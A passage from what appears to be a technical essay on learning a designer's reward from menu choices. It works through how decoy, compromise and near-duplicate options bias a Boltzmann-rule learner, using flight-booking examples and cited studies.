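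Repetition should weaken the effects, because people settle into a way of answering or remember their earlier answers, and the simulated designer answered 20 menus in each experiment. Unfamiliar trade-offs should strengthen them. Most people know roughly what they would pay for a quieter hotel room, but few have thought about how many extra seconds a robot should take to keep a little further from a vase. Designers would face unfamiliar trade-offs like this because the menus are meant to cover behaviours they would never choose freely.

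These considerations don't support a numerical estimate of δ for designers. They do suggest that middle options are a greater concern than decoys when the machine displays weights, and that both are concerns when it displays behaviour.

### Which menus would a machine show?

Mindermann and colleagues choose each menu by how much the machine can expect to learn from the answer:

information(menu) = H(answer) − average over r of H(answer | r)

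H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the machine's uncertainty about which candidate Alice will pick. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the machine knew her true reward r, averaged over the rewards it considers possible. Subtracting the second term stops the machine from selecting questions whose answers are unpredictable only because Alice is inconsistent.

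In the earlier example, avoiding an overnight flight is worth $0, $1, $2, $3 or $4 to Alice with equal probability, and β is 1 per dollar. For a menu with an $8 and a $9 daytime flight, both terms are 0.84 bits, so the machine's expected information gain is zero. For the menu with the $6 overnight flight and the $8 daytime flight, the terms are 1 bit and 0.75 bits, so the expected gain is 0.25 bits.

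Checking every menu would take too long, because a pool of 100 candidates contains about 75 million menus of five. Instead, the machine starts with one candidate picked at random, tries adding each of the others, keeps the one that gives the most information, and repeats this until the menu is full. That takes about 400 calculations, and in the simulations it worked as well as searching through 10,000 random menus.

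Whether this procedure adds decoys or near-duplicates depends on what else is in the pool. Suppose the only unknown is how many dollars three more hours of sleep are worth to Alice, again 0 to 4 with equal probability.

| Menu | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|
| $6 at 4 a.m. and $8 at 7 a.m. | 0.253 |
| $6 at 4 a.m. and $10 at 10 a.m. | 0.537 |
| The same two, plus $7 at 4 a.m. (a decoy) | 0.535 |
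| The same two, plus another $6 flight at 4 a.m. (a duplicate) | 0.526 |
| The same two, plus $8 at 7 a.m. (a middle option) | 0.481 |

No third flight makes the menu more informative than the two extremes alone. But the procedure fills every menu to a fixed size, and if it has to add one of these three, it adds the decoy. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann rule expects Alice to pick the decoy only seldom, so her choice should reveal almost as much as it would with just the two extremes. By the same rule, adding the duplicate would lose slightly more information, and adding the middle flight would lose the most.

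The random start can still produce a compromise menu. If the first candidate results in booking the $8 flight, the machine adds one of its neighbours and then the other, because that raises the information from 0.253 to 0.481.

This example has only one unknown. When the machine is also uncertain about layovers or airlines, a candidate that differs on one of those will usually provide more information than a decoy or a duplicate would. With 20 features, as in the simulations, these fillers should be rare at first and become more likely as less uncertainty remains.

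The questions also get harder for Alice. Early on, the machine can offer big contrasts, which she finds easy. Once it has narrowed the value of three hours to between $2.50 and $3.50, the useful menus have a trade-off in that range, and she is nearly indifferent between the options. Huber and colleagues named near-indifference as one of the conditions for a decoy effect, so late menus may be the most open to distortion.

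### Decoys need a defect, but middle options don't

A decoy can only reach the menu if some candidate objective leads to a dominated behaviour, and a sensible objective never does. Score each attribute so that Alice wants more of it, and let f_i(π) be the average amount of attribute i that behaviour π delivers. A candidate with weights w_i leads to the behaviour π with the highest total, Σ w_i f_i(π). Now suppose that another available behaviour, π′, is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Then

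Σ w_i f_i(π′) − Σ w_i f_i(π) = Σ w_i [f_i(π′) − f_i(π)]

If every weight is positive, no term on the right is negative and at least one is positive, so π′ has a higher total than π. This contradicts the assumption that π had the highest total. Therefore, a behaviour that is exactly optimal for strictly positive weights can't be dominated by any other behaviour available in the same environment.

So no candidate with sensible weights would book the $7 overnight flight while an otherwise identical $6 flight is on sale. Something has to be wrong with the candidate or with the software that carries it out:

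- **A zero weight.** Both candidates in the original flight example ignore layovers, so the software might book a flight with a stop when an equally cheap nonstop flight is available.
- **A weight with the wrong sign.** Mindermann and colleagues drew weights evenly from −9 to 9, so each has a one in two chance of pointing the wrong way. The chance that all 20 point the right way is about one in a million.
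- **A noisy policy.** Their navigation software favours better moves but doesn't always take them.
- **Imperfect training.** An agent may not have learned to do what its reward function asks.

The last of these is common when language models write the rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows a run in which a system called Eureka produced eight reward functions for pressing a button. The best one trained a robot that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst one produced a robot that never succeeded. A complete failure is a poor decoy because every other candidate beats it, so it doesn't make any one of them look better than the rest. A worse-trained copy of one good candidate would be more effective. Such copies may well appear in later rounds, when these systems mainly adjust the coefficients of rewards they have already written.

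Defects don't guarantee decoys either. In the simulated shopping problems, which had 100 flights with 20 random attributes each, the chance that any flight dominated another on all 20 was only about 1%. But a person won't compare 20 attributes. If Alice looks only at price and hour, and the candidates' choices depend mostly on the other 18 attributes, the flights she sees will have close to random prices and hours. The price and hour rankings of three such flights can line up in six about equally likely ways. In two of them, one flight beats a second on both attributes, while the third beats each of them on one attribute and loses on the other. About a third of such menus would therefore look to her like a target, a competitor and a decoy, even if every weight were positive.

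A middle option can come from a candidate with no defect. If the 7 a.m. flight cost $7.50 instead of $8, it would be the best of the three for anyone who values three hours of sleep at between $1.50 and $2.50, and a candidate with weights in that range would lead to booking it. When only two attributes matter, sensible candidates that lead to three different outcomes always produce a middle option. None of the three outcomes dominates another, so the cheapest must have the worst hour and the most expensive the best, which leaves the third in between on both. Removing defective candidates would therefore eliminate decoys on those two attributes but would not reduce the compromise effect.

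### Could language models stand in for designers?

Language models' choices depend on the menu, but not reliably in the way people's do. This limits their use as a substitute for people, even though they can choose from thousands of menus for very little money.

An early study, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), found that a decoy made the language model Flan-T5 choose a cheaper target 20 percentage points more often but a more expensive target 18 points less often. *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) reported that several GPT models showed decoy, repulsion, compromise and similarity effects, with some differences from people.

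In the newest tests, language models' choices depend strongly on the menu. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between two investments, then added a third that was worse than both. People might be expected to ignore the third, since it favours neither of the others. The models scored between 0.12 and 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the odds between the original two didn't change. On a single menu, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a shift of 1.1 in log odds, or about a threefold change in the odds. The models had to answer immediately with one letter, so models that reason first may do better.

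In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested a commercial model that sorts texts into categories and gives a probability for each. Every kind of category they added, even an irrelevant one that got almost no probability, changed the odds between the right answer and its strongest rival, typically by 0.2 to 0.5. A category that resembled the rival took probability from it, which matches the direction of a similarity effect and is the opposite of a decoy effect. Sorting texts has right answers, though, which makes it quite different from choosing what one wants.

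Even when models shift in the same direction as people, they may do so for different reasons. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models cues that lead people to buy either for pleasure or for practical use. The pleasure cues made every model choose the premium product more often. Such cues are supposed to make people care less about price and more about quality, but only 26% of the model-cue combinations tested for this showed both changes. The size of the shift can also differ from people's. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), 17 models acting as shoppers reacted far more strongly than people do to ratings, prices and nudges.

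The most direct check is *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and asked it to respond as that person would. In one study, 501 people and their digital twins chose among printers, televisions and phone plans described by price and quality. Only the people showed a decoy effect. The twins showed a reversed compromise effect, while the people showed none overall, although those who took longer to choose did show one. When there were two options, a twin matched its own person's choice only 58% of the time.

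A user study run on language models instead of people could therefore get the direction of an effect wrong, and a machine that used the result to correct Alice's picks might make its inference worse. Models could still help researchers find confusing menus before recruiting people. When a model does the choosing, its own context effects matter too. The system in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* limits these effects because its judging model never compares more than two driving agents at once.

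## How far would a decoy or a compromise option mislead the learner?

A learner that ignores the rest of the menu mistakes a context shift for a difference in value. Over many answers, it misjudges the gap between two candidates by δ/β, the context shift divided by the designer's reliability. In the flight example, a decoy effect of ordinary size would make Alice's $3 dislike of overnight flights look like about $2.18. That error would make no difference on most later bookings, but it could be expensive on a few.

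### Where the error comes from

Suppose Alice picks option i from menu M with probability proportional to

exp(β · v(i) + t(i, M))

Here v(i) is what option i is worth to her, and t(i, M) is a context term, the boost or penalty the option gets from the others on the menu. *DeepHalo* (2026), which describes a neural network model of choice, expresses all three effects this way. A decoy makes the term positive for its target, a similar option makes it negative for its neighbour, and a pair of extreme options makes it positive for the option between them.

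Only the difference between two context terms affects the odds of a over b, and that difference, t(a, M) − t(b, M), is the context shift δ. Write g for the true gap, v(a) − v(b), so that the log odds are β · g + δ. A context-blind learner leaves out δ and takes them to be β · ĝ, where ĝ is its estimate of the gap. As answers accumulate, the proportions in which Alice picks a and b settle down, and the posterior concentrates on the gap that reproduces them:

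β · ĝ = β · g + δ

ĝ = g + δ/β

If the shift favours the better option, the learner overestimates how strongly Alice prefers it. If it favours the worse option and the true gap is smaller than δ/β, ĝ has the wrong sign, and the learner concludes that Alice prefers the option she likes less.

The derivation assumes that the learner knows β, that Alice gives many answers, and that δ is the same every time. It also assumes that the learner estimates the gap only from Alice's picks of a or b. This is justified under the Boltzmann rule, where other options don't affect the odds between those two.

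A wrong β only rescales the estimated gap and can't change its sign. If the learner assumes β′ when the true value is β, its estimate becomes (β · g + δ)/β′. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give a general version of this result, in which a Boltzmann learner with the wrong β still ranks all behaviours correctly. So assuming that Alice is more careless than she is won't correct a context shift. A lower β′ makes the mistaken gap bigger, because it takes a larger difference in value to explain the same picks.

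As Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, reward learning nevertheless usually applies one fixed β to every answer, which amounts to assuming that all departures from the rule, including context shifts, are random noise. They simulated preference data in which a biased response beat the correct one three times out of four. A learner with a fixed β can only interpret those proportions as a log-odds gap of 1.1 in favour of the biased response.

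### A decoy for the overnight flight

Alice is choosing between a $6 overnight flight and an $8 daytime flight, and would pay $3 to avoid a night in the air, so the daytime flight is worth $1 more to her. The machine adds a $7 overnight flight, the decoy for the $6 one. Let β be 0.5 per dollar, the numerical value that Mindermann and colleagues used in their simulations. The log odds of the $6 flight over the $8 one are then 0.5 × (2 − 3) + δ, and the learner's estimate of the $3 penalty is

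3 − δ/0.5 = 3 − 2δ

| δ | A setting with a shift of this size | Share of the $6 flight against the $8 one | Estimated penalty | Flight the learner thinks Alice prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | Logos and signs, where decoys backfired | 29% | $3.80 | $8 daytime |
| 0 | No context effect | 38% | $3.00 | $8 daytime |
| 0.04 | Wine purchases, lower estimate | 39% | $2.92 | $8 daytime |
| 0.41 | The large registered report, average | 48% | $2.18 | $8 daytime, by 18 cents |
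| 0.67 | The same experiment, decoy listed first | 54% | $1.66 | $6 overnight |
| 1.5 | Paper towels in 2014 | 73% | $0.00 | $6 overnight |

The inferred preference reverses when δ exceeds 0.5, because the estimated penalty then falls below the $2 price difference. The average decoy effect in the registered report is just below 0.5, and the effect for its most favourable page order is above it. A shift as large as the one for paper towels would completely hide Alice's dislike of overnight flights.

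The result depends heavily on β. If Alice were four times as reliable, with β at 2 per dollar, the average effect would move the estimate only to about $2.80, and only a δ above 2 would reverse her preference. A careful designer is therefore much harder to misread, unless care also increases δ, as the experiments on justification and on serotonin suggest it sometimes might.

### One answer and many answers

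A designer may see any given menu only once, and a single answer can't mislead the learner by much. Suppose the learner considers just two possibilities and gives them equal probability. Either the target is better, and the log odds of picking it would be 1 without the decoy, or the competitor is better, and they would be −1. Alice picks the target. A context-blind learner calculates the probability that the target is better as

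0.731 / (0.731 + 0.269) = 0.73

If the decoy adds 0.41 to the log odds in both cases, they are really 1.41 and −0.59, and the correct probability is

0.804 / (0.804 + 0.357) = 0.69

If Alice picks the competitor instead, the learner is 73% sure that the competitor is better. It should be 77% sure, because she picked the competitor in spite of the decoy. Either way, the error is about four percentage points.

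The effect of more answers depends on the size of the true gap. In this example, each answer moves the learner's log odds by 1 towards the option Alice picked, so in the long run the learner favours the option she picks more often. If the competitor is better, she picks the target 36% of the time with the decoy and 27% without it. The learner therefore still reaches the right conclusion with the decoy, but it needs more answers than it would without it.

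If the two possible log odds are instead 0.3 and −0.3, then after one pick of the target the learner puts the probability that the target is better at 57%. The correct figure is 56%, so the error is smaller than before. But if the competitor is again the better option, the decoy now raises Alice's picks of the target from 43% to 53%, so she picks the worse option more often than the better one. Over 20 answers, the decoy raises the chance that the learner favors the worse option from about 18% to about 51%. Over a thousand answers, that chance is about 96%, and by then the learner is usually almost certain.

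Bias can also be compared with noise. When picks split fairly evenly, the log odds estimated from n answers are typically off by about 2/√n. This error falls to 0.41 after about 24 answers, close to the 20 menus in each of the simulations by Mindermann and colleagues. It takes about 2,500 answers to fall to 0.04, the size of the shift in the wine purchases. That is far more than any designer will give, so a shift that small can be safely ignored.

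More answers do reduce the error if they come from menus without the same shift. If only one menu in five includes the overnight decoy and δ is 0.41, the estimated penalty settles at $2.83, so about a fifth of the original error remains. If the shifts vary at random from menu to menu and average zero, they act roughly like extra noise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, draw the same distinction for the people whose comparisons train language models. Their untested hypothesis is that stressful work changes what these raters prefer. The effect would fade as the data grew if each rater's state varied independently around a stable preference, but it would persist if working conditions kept pushing judgements the same way.

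### When nobody picks the decoy

The formula in Mindermann and colleagues' method divides by a sum over the whole menu, including the decoy, a $7 overnight flight. With β at 0.5, the learner predicts that Alice will pick that flight about 61 times for every 100 times she picks the $6 one. People hardly ever pick a decoy, and the learner treats the missing picks as evidence that Alice avoids overnight flights.

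This error goes in the opposite direction to the decoy effect. If Alice never picks the $7 flight, the estimated penalty after many answers is

3 + (1/0.5) × ln(1 + exp(−0.5)) − 2δ ≈ 3.95 − 2δ

The learner would overestimate the penalty by 95 cents if there were no decoy effect. When δ is 0.41, it estimates the penalty at $3.13, which is closer to the truth than its estimate would be with either error alone.

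The two errors nearly cancel only because of the particular values of β and the $1 price difference between the overnight flights, so the cancellation can't be relied on. If the decoy cost $12, even the learner would predict few picks for it, and with the same δ the estimate would be $2.28. δ/β measures the error from the shift itself, but the full error also depends on how often the designer picks the third option.

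We can also describe Alice as discarding the $7 flight at a glance and then choosing between the other two, while the learner assumed she had weighed all three. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) study mistakes of this kind in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed a plainer, cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

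### A middle option

The same calculation works for the flights that cost $6 at 4 a.m., $8 at 7 a.m. and $10 at 10 a.m. Let h be what three more hours of sleep are worth to Alice, and suppose it is $1.50. She should take the $6 flight, since each later departure costs $2 more. The $10 flight makes the $8 one the middle option and adds δ to its log odds against the $6 flight. A learner that compares only those two will estimate h as

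1.50 + δ/0.5 = 1.50 + 2δ

For a δ of 0.16, the rough average across the five studies that tested all three effects, the estimate is $1.82, and the learner still gets Alice's preference right. For the 0.57 that the premium toothpaste produced, the estimate is $2.64. Any value above $2 makes the latest flight, at $10, the best buy. Alice's bias toward the $8 flight would therefore lead the learner to book the $10 one, which is the worst of the three for her.

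Counting the picks for all three flights changes the result. If being in the middle helps the $8 flight equally against both of its neighbours, extra middle picks pull the estimate towards $2, where all three flights are equally good, and never past it. With a δ of 0.57, h comes out at $1.60, a small error that causes no reversal. This no longer holds if Alice avoids the $10 flight altogether, as nearly all the toothpaste buyers avoided the premium brand. The learner then treats the missing picks as evidence that sleep matters little to her and estimates h at $0.64.

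A compromise effect can raise the estimate, lower it or barely change it, depending on how often the designer picks the extreme options.

### Cheap in training, expensive in deployment

A reversal on the training menu can't cost Alice much, because it happens only when the true gap is smaller than δ/β. With β at 0.5 and δ at 0.41, she could lose at most 82 cents by getting the wrong one of two flights. In the example with the $6 and $8 flights, she loses nothing, because the learner still books the right flight even though it underestimates her dislike of overnight travel by 82 cents. A test in the training environment would therefore not reveal the error.

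In deployment, the same penalty may apply many times over. Suppose the software has to choose between an itinerary with ten overnight legs and one with ten daytime legs that costs $22 more. The learner estimates that Alice would pay $21.80 to avoid the ten nights, so it books the overnight itinerary. She would actually pay $30 to avoid them, so she is $8 worse off. The error per night hasn't changed, but the test environment has ten times as many overnight legs.

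Most bookings won't look like that. Suppose each trip involves one night, and the discount for flying overnight is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $6. The learner books the wrong flight only when the discount falls between its estimate of the penalty and the true penalty of $3.

| δ | Estimated penalty | Trips booked wrongly | Average loss on those trips | Average loss over all trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
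| 0.04 | $2.92 | 1% | 4 cents | less than 0.1 cents |
| 0.41 | $2.18 | 14% | 41 cents | 6 cents |
| 1.5 | $0.00 | 50% | $1.50 | 75 cents |

The average loss over all trips grows with the square of the error, because a larger error produces more wrong bookings and makes each one worse. When δ is 0.41, the median loss is zero.

Freedman and colleagues found a similar pattern, with many harmless errors and a few terrible ones. They simulated a person demonstrating a route across a grid that contained lava and a goal. The person chose the best route from one set of options, while the robot assumed the person had chosen from a different set. The researchers divided the mismatches into five kinds and ran 24 trials of each. They measured regret by comparing the robot's route with the one it would have taken if it had been given the right set.

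Median regret was zero for all five kinds of mismatch, since the robot's belief usually didn't change enough to alter its route. Mean regret was also close to zero for three of them. For the worst kind, mean regret was 2.06, with a maximum of 24.7, in a task where reaching the goal was worth 2. In those trials, the person hadn't considered the best route, and the robot's set lacked some of the routes the person had considered. The route they demonstrated could then be the worst one in the robot's set. A person who had chosen the better of two poor routes appeared to have chosen the longest available route, which also had the most lava, so the robot inferred that they preferred long routes and lava.

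A menu on a screen rules out that worst case as long as the designer chooses from it, because the robot then knows every option she might be considering. But she can still overlook one. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, since "goal" suggests a place to stop. In that grid, the best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot treated that route as one the person had rejected, and its regret was 0.666. A designer who skims a menu of five videos and misses the best one would cause the same kind of error.

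The researchers also prove that these mismatches do no harm on average under two conditions. The person must give the same feedback whichever set they see, and swapping the person's set with the robot's must give an equally likely pair. Then, for every mismatch that hurts, the swapped one helps by the same amount. This is somewhat reassuring about random misunderstandings, but it doesn't cover context effects, because a decoy works by changing the person's answer.

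### How one error leads to the next menu

The learner in Active Inverse Reward Design also uses what it has inferred so far to choose the next menu, so a mistake about Alice can affect which options it offers her. Once it estimates her penalty at about $2.18, the most informative menu offers a daytime flight that costs about $2.18 more than an overnight one, because the learner predicts she will pick each about 50% of the time. Without a decoy, Alice would pick the daytime flight about 60% of the time, and the learner's estimate would slowly recover as it observed more daytime picks than it had predicted.

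If the new menu includes another decoy for the overnight flight with the same δ, the learner never starts to recover. The shift cancels Alice's remaining preference for the daytime flight, so she picks the two flights equally often, exactly as the learner predicts. On menus like this, an Alice who would pay $3 and responds to decoys gives the same answers as an Alice who would pay $2.18 and ignores them.

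Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a theorem of this type about someone who learns by trial and error which of several options succeeds most often. If the person misperceives successes and failures at fixed rates, their choices follow exactly the same probabilities as those of someone who perceives outcomes correctly but whose options have different success rates. An observer who sees only the choices can't do better than guess which of the two people it is watching, however long it watches. Forcing failures and seeing whether the person gives up on an option can reveal a bias that grows with the person's confidence, but it can fail to reveal a fixed one. A machine that writes menus has an advantage over this observer because it can remove the decoy.

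It may not do so, however, because a learner that is confident about overnight flights has little to gain from asking about them again. It will ask about layovers or airlines instead. Mindermann and colleagues saw this kind of confidence in one of their simulations, where the designer's true reward included interactions between features but the learner assumed a simple weighted sum. The learner's uncertainty became low, yet it lost a lot of reward in new environments.

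Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, explain that active learners are especially vulnerable to a wrong model because they use it both to interpret the answers and to choose the questions. The paper splits a learner's prediction error into one part from the model being wrong, one from limited data, and a third that depends on whether those two errors push in the same direction. Choosing questions only for their information does not control the third part. In one experiment, which fitted a straight line to data from a curve, a learner that asked the most informative questions did worse than one that also kept its questions similar to the cases it would meet later.

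The closest evidence comes from Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. They simulated people answering up to 50 questions, each comparing two cases, such as patients who need a kidney. The learner assumed that people add up weighted features. When the simulated people used decision trees instead and the cases had few features, carefully chosen questions led to predictions no more accurate than random questions did, and sometimes less accurate. Random noise in the answers did much less harm, and the Bayesian method kept its advantage over random questions even when the noise was heavy. Each question had only two options, so nobody has yet shown how much a context effect would reduce the benefit of choosing menus actively. The results do suggest that a context effect would do more harm than an equal amount of random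 noise.

### Does a nearly correct model of choice give a nearly correct reward?

A constant δ is a convenient assumption, but real designers will depart from the Boltzmann rule in less regular ways. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that a small error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For tasks with a continuous range of actions, they prove that whatever actions the learner has observed, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one, with a squared error that can exceed half the largest possible value.

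Hong and colleagues built this person by giving them a peculiar attraction to exactly the actions the learner had observed, and they think such people are unlikely to exist. Reassuringly, they also prove that the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the divergence between the model's choice probabilities and the person's, provided that the logarithm of the choice probabilities curves downwards as the reward parameters change. This condition roughly means that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate even better never makes them switch to vanilla.

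The flight example with a constant δ meets the condition if the penalty is the only unknown and has a limited range. Halving δ halves the error in dollars. Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations of people who were short-sighted or underestimated the role of chance. They also recorded ten people trying to land a simulated spacecraft, and the inferred reward improved steadily as the learner's model came closer to how those people flew.

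Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic, and they criticise how Hong and colleagues measure error. Two reward functions can be almost equal numerically and still rank all behaviours in opposite orders. This happens, for example, if one gives a robot 0.01 points for each patch of grass and the other takes 0.01 away. They also object that the reassuring result assumes a single best-fitting reward function, but most real problems have many. Using a measure based on how rewards rank behaviours, they prove that neither the Boltzmann rule nor any other continuous model of behaviour can guarantee an accurate reward if the person's behaviour may differ even slightly from the model.

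Both results are compatible with the flight example. However small δ is, some designer has a true gap smaller than δ/β, and the learner will get that designer's preference backwards. The mistake is tiny in dollars, but it reverses the ranking, which is the worst ranking error possible with two options. Which measure matters depends on the environment where the machine will be deployed, and as Hong and colleagues acknowledge, some environments amplify small disagreements between the inferred reward and the true one. We therefore can't bound the loss without knowing something about that environment.

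A biased answer can still be useful. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared learners that knew how a simulated person was irrational with learners that wrongly assumed the Boltzmann rule. The wrong assumption did far more harm than the irrationality itself. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead, so it headed for a nearby reward instead of a better one farther away. A learner that assumed the Boltzmann rule concluded that the distant reward couldn't be much better.

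Decoys seem to be a similar case. In the example with a single answer and log odds of 1 or −1, the learner gets 0.160 bits of information on average from a menu without a decoy. With the decoy, a learner that knows δ still gets 0.154 bits, so nearly all of the harm comes from leaving δ out of the calculation.

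## What happens when several candidates are nearly the same?

Suppose Alice's menu has one candidate objective that books a daytime flight and three that book the same overnight flight. If she first decides between day and night, and after choosing night picks one of the three at random, each overnight candidate gets only a third of the overnight picks. A learner that uses the Boltzmann rule infers from those small shares that she dislikes flying overnight. It overrates the daytime candidate by ln 3, or 1.10, in log odds, which is well over twice the average decoy effect of 0.41. The error comes from the learner's model of Alice, since her way of choosing is reasonable.

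Such menus are easy to produce by accident, because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. If an overnight flight costs $6 and a daytime flight costs $8, any candidate with an overnight penalty below $2 leads the machine to book the overnight flight. Candidates with penalties of $0, $1 and $1.50 therefore have different weights but produce the same booking. Searching for informative menus does little to exclude such duplicates, since a duplicate barely lowers the expected information gain.

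### Debreu's recordings

Tversky illustrated the similarity effect with a record shopper, an example the economist Gérard Debreu had raised in 1960 as an objection to Luce's choice axiom. Kruis, Maris and colleagues quote the original in *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019). The options are a Debussy quartet and two recordings of Beethoven's eighth symphony by the same orchestra under different conductors. The listener picks the Debussy over either Beethoven recording with probability 3/5, and picks each Beethoven recording half the time when choosing between those two.

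Suppose a listener is choosing between one Debussy recording and two Beethoven recordings that differ only in their conductor, which doesn't matter to him. Luce's axiom gives the three recordings weights of 3, 2 and 2, so he picks Debussy with probability 3/5 when only one Beethoven recording is on offer, but with probability 3/7, or 43%, when both are. Adding the second Beethoven recording therefore makes him more likely to choose Beethoven than Debussy. The intuitive answer is that he should still pick Debussy with probability 3/5, and each Beethoven recording with probability 1/5.

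The same reasoning works for any number of copies. Let q be the chance that Alice picks the lone candidate when it faces a single rival. Add copies of the rival until there are k of them, and suppose that she still picks the lone candidate with probability q. The learner can work out that the copies are worth the same to her, so for an estimated gap ĝ between the lone candidate and any one copy it expects

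P(lone candidate) = exp(β · ĝ) / [exp(β · ĝ) + k]

Setting this equal to q gives

β · ĝ = ln[q / (1 − q)] + ln k

The first term on the right is the true log odds, so the learner's error is ln k. The error is the same however Alice breaks the tie between the copies, even if she always takes the first one on the list.

The table applies this to a case where Alice would pay $3 to avoid an overnight flight and β is 0.5 per dollar. The last column shows the share of picks the daytime candidate would need against a single overnight candidate for the learner to rate the daytime one better.

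| Overnight candidates on the menu | Error in log odds | Estimated penalty | Share needed to look better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $3.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.69 | $4.39 | 33% |
| 3 | 1.10 | $5.20 | 25% |
| 4 | 1.39 | $5.77 | 20% |

Suppose a menu of five candidates contains four near-copies of one objective and a single different one. Even if Alice would reject the different one three times out of four in a straight choice between the two objectives, it can still appear to be her favourite. She picks it 25% of the time, while the four copies split the remaining 75%, or about 19% each if she chooses evenly among them.

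Whether real people behave like this depends on where their mistakes come from. Yellott's theorem implies that the Boltzmann rule fits a person who misjudges each option separately. If Alice watched three videos of the same behaviour and made a separate error about each, that behaviour would have three chances to look best. She would then pick it more often than if the menu had only one copy, and the learner would be right to expect this. But if she overestimates the misery of one overnight flight, she probably overestimates it for all of them, so adding more overnight flights to the menu wouldn't give them more chances to look best.

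### Left or right around an obstacle

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested this by asking people online to choose a short route across a grid from a start to a goal, avoiding an obstacle in the middle. One group saw a route to the left of the obstacle and its mirror image to the right. The other group saw the same two routes plus two more on the right, with the same length, colour and number of turns. Both groups also saw a route straight through the obstacle as an attention check, which three of the 80 participants failed.

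When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% of people went left. Based on that figure, the Boltzmann rule predicts that 23% would go left when there were three good routes on the right, but 41% did.

A context-blind learner would badly misread the second group. In the first group, the log odds of the left route over the right one are ln(0.475 / 0.525), or −0.10, so people slightly preferred the right. In the second group, the learner divides the other 59% among three routes and gets

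ln[0.41 / (0.59 / 3)] = 0.73

It would infer that people favour the left route over any given right-hand route by about two to one. The context shift (δ) between the groups is 0.83, about three quarters of ln 3.

Only 37 people saw the larger menu, so that estimate is rough. Their 41% differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction of 23% but not from 47.5%. However, the test treated the 47.5% as exact, and it came from just 40 people. A 95% interval for δ that allows for chance in both groups runs from about zero to 1.7. The right-hand routes also weren't perfect copies, since people liked one more than the other two.

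Each person also made only one choice, so Davis-Stober and colleagues' warning about group data applies, and the shift could appear even if everyone had a fixed preference for one side. The experiment therefore can't show how one designer would choose from a series of menus containing near-copies. It does show that a learner that pools many people's choices can make wrong inferences even if each person is consistent.

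### Counting near-copies as one option

To build a choice model that handles copies properly, Bobu and colleagues started from the attribute rule, which the economists Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer proposed in 2014. Under this rule, a person first picks an attribute, with a probability proportional to its value, and then picks one of the options that have it. If Debreu's listener gives "Debussy" a value of 3 and "Beethoven's eighth" a value of 2, he picks Debussy with probability 3/5 and each of the two Beethoven recordings with probability 1/5. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) has a smaller example, in which two options share one attribute and a third has a different attribute of equal value. A person picks the third option half the time, whether it is offered with one of the others or both.

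Routes rarely fall into such neat classes, because most pairs are neither identical nor completely different. Bobu and colleagues therefore replaced shared attributes with a degree of similarity. In the notation used for Alice, their model is

P(i) ∝ exp(β · v(i)) / S(i)

S(i) = the sum of s(i, j) over every option j on the menu, including i itself

Here s(i, j) measures how similar two options are. It can be scaled to equal 1 for identical options, and it falls towards 0 along a bell-shaped curve as their features differ more. Three identical routes that resemble nothing else each have an S of 3, so together they count as one route. For the grid experiment, the model predicts that 47.5% will still go left.

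Partial similarity gives intermediate results. Suppose three options are equally good, two of them have a similarity of 0.5 to each other, and the third resembles neither. The two similar options each have an S of 1.5 and therefore a weight of 2/3. The third has a weight of 1, so it gets 43% of the picks. It would get 33% under the Boltzmann rule and 50% if the other two were exact copies.

S is the same for every option if the curve is so narrow that no option resembles another, or so wide that all options resemble each other equally. The model then reduces to the Boltzmann rule. Bobu and colleagues set the width automatically, using a sample of the available routes.

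In simulations testing how much the choice of model matters for inference, simulated people demonstrated routes past two objects while a robot tried to infer whether they wanted to stay close to each object or keep away. Half the simulated people chose routes by the Boltzmann rule and half by the similarity-weighted model, and the robot interpreted each set of demonstrations with both models. Across eight possible goals and 1,200 sets of demonstrations for each kind of person, the robot gave the true goal a higher probability when its model matched the person. A correct model would be expected to do better, so these simulations show how much the wrong model harms inference, while only the experiment with real people provides evidence about which model is right.

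According to Bobu and colleagues, a Boltzmann learner learns too little from choices with many near-copies and too much from choices with few. Suppose Alice picks once from a menu of three copies and one lone candidate, treating the copies as one option. The learner initially thinks it equally likely that the log odds of the lone candidate over a copy are 1 or −1. After either pick, it should be 73% sure that the option she picked is better. If she picks the lone candidate, a Boltzmann learner becomes 81% sure that it is better, because it overestimates how often she would pick a copy. If she picks a copy, it becomes only 63% sure that the copies are better.

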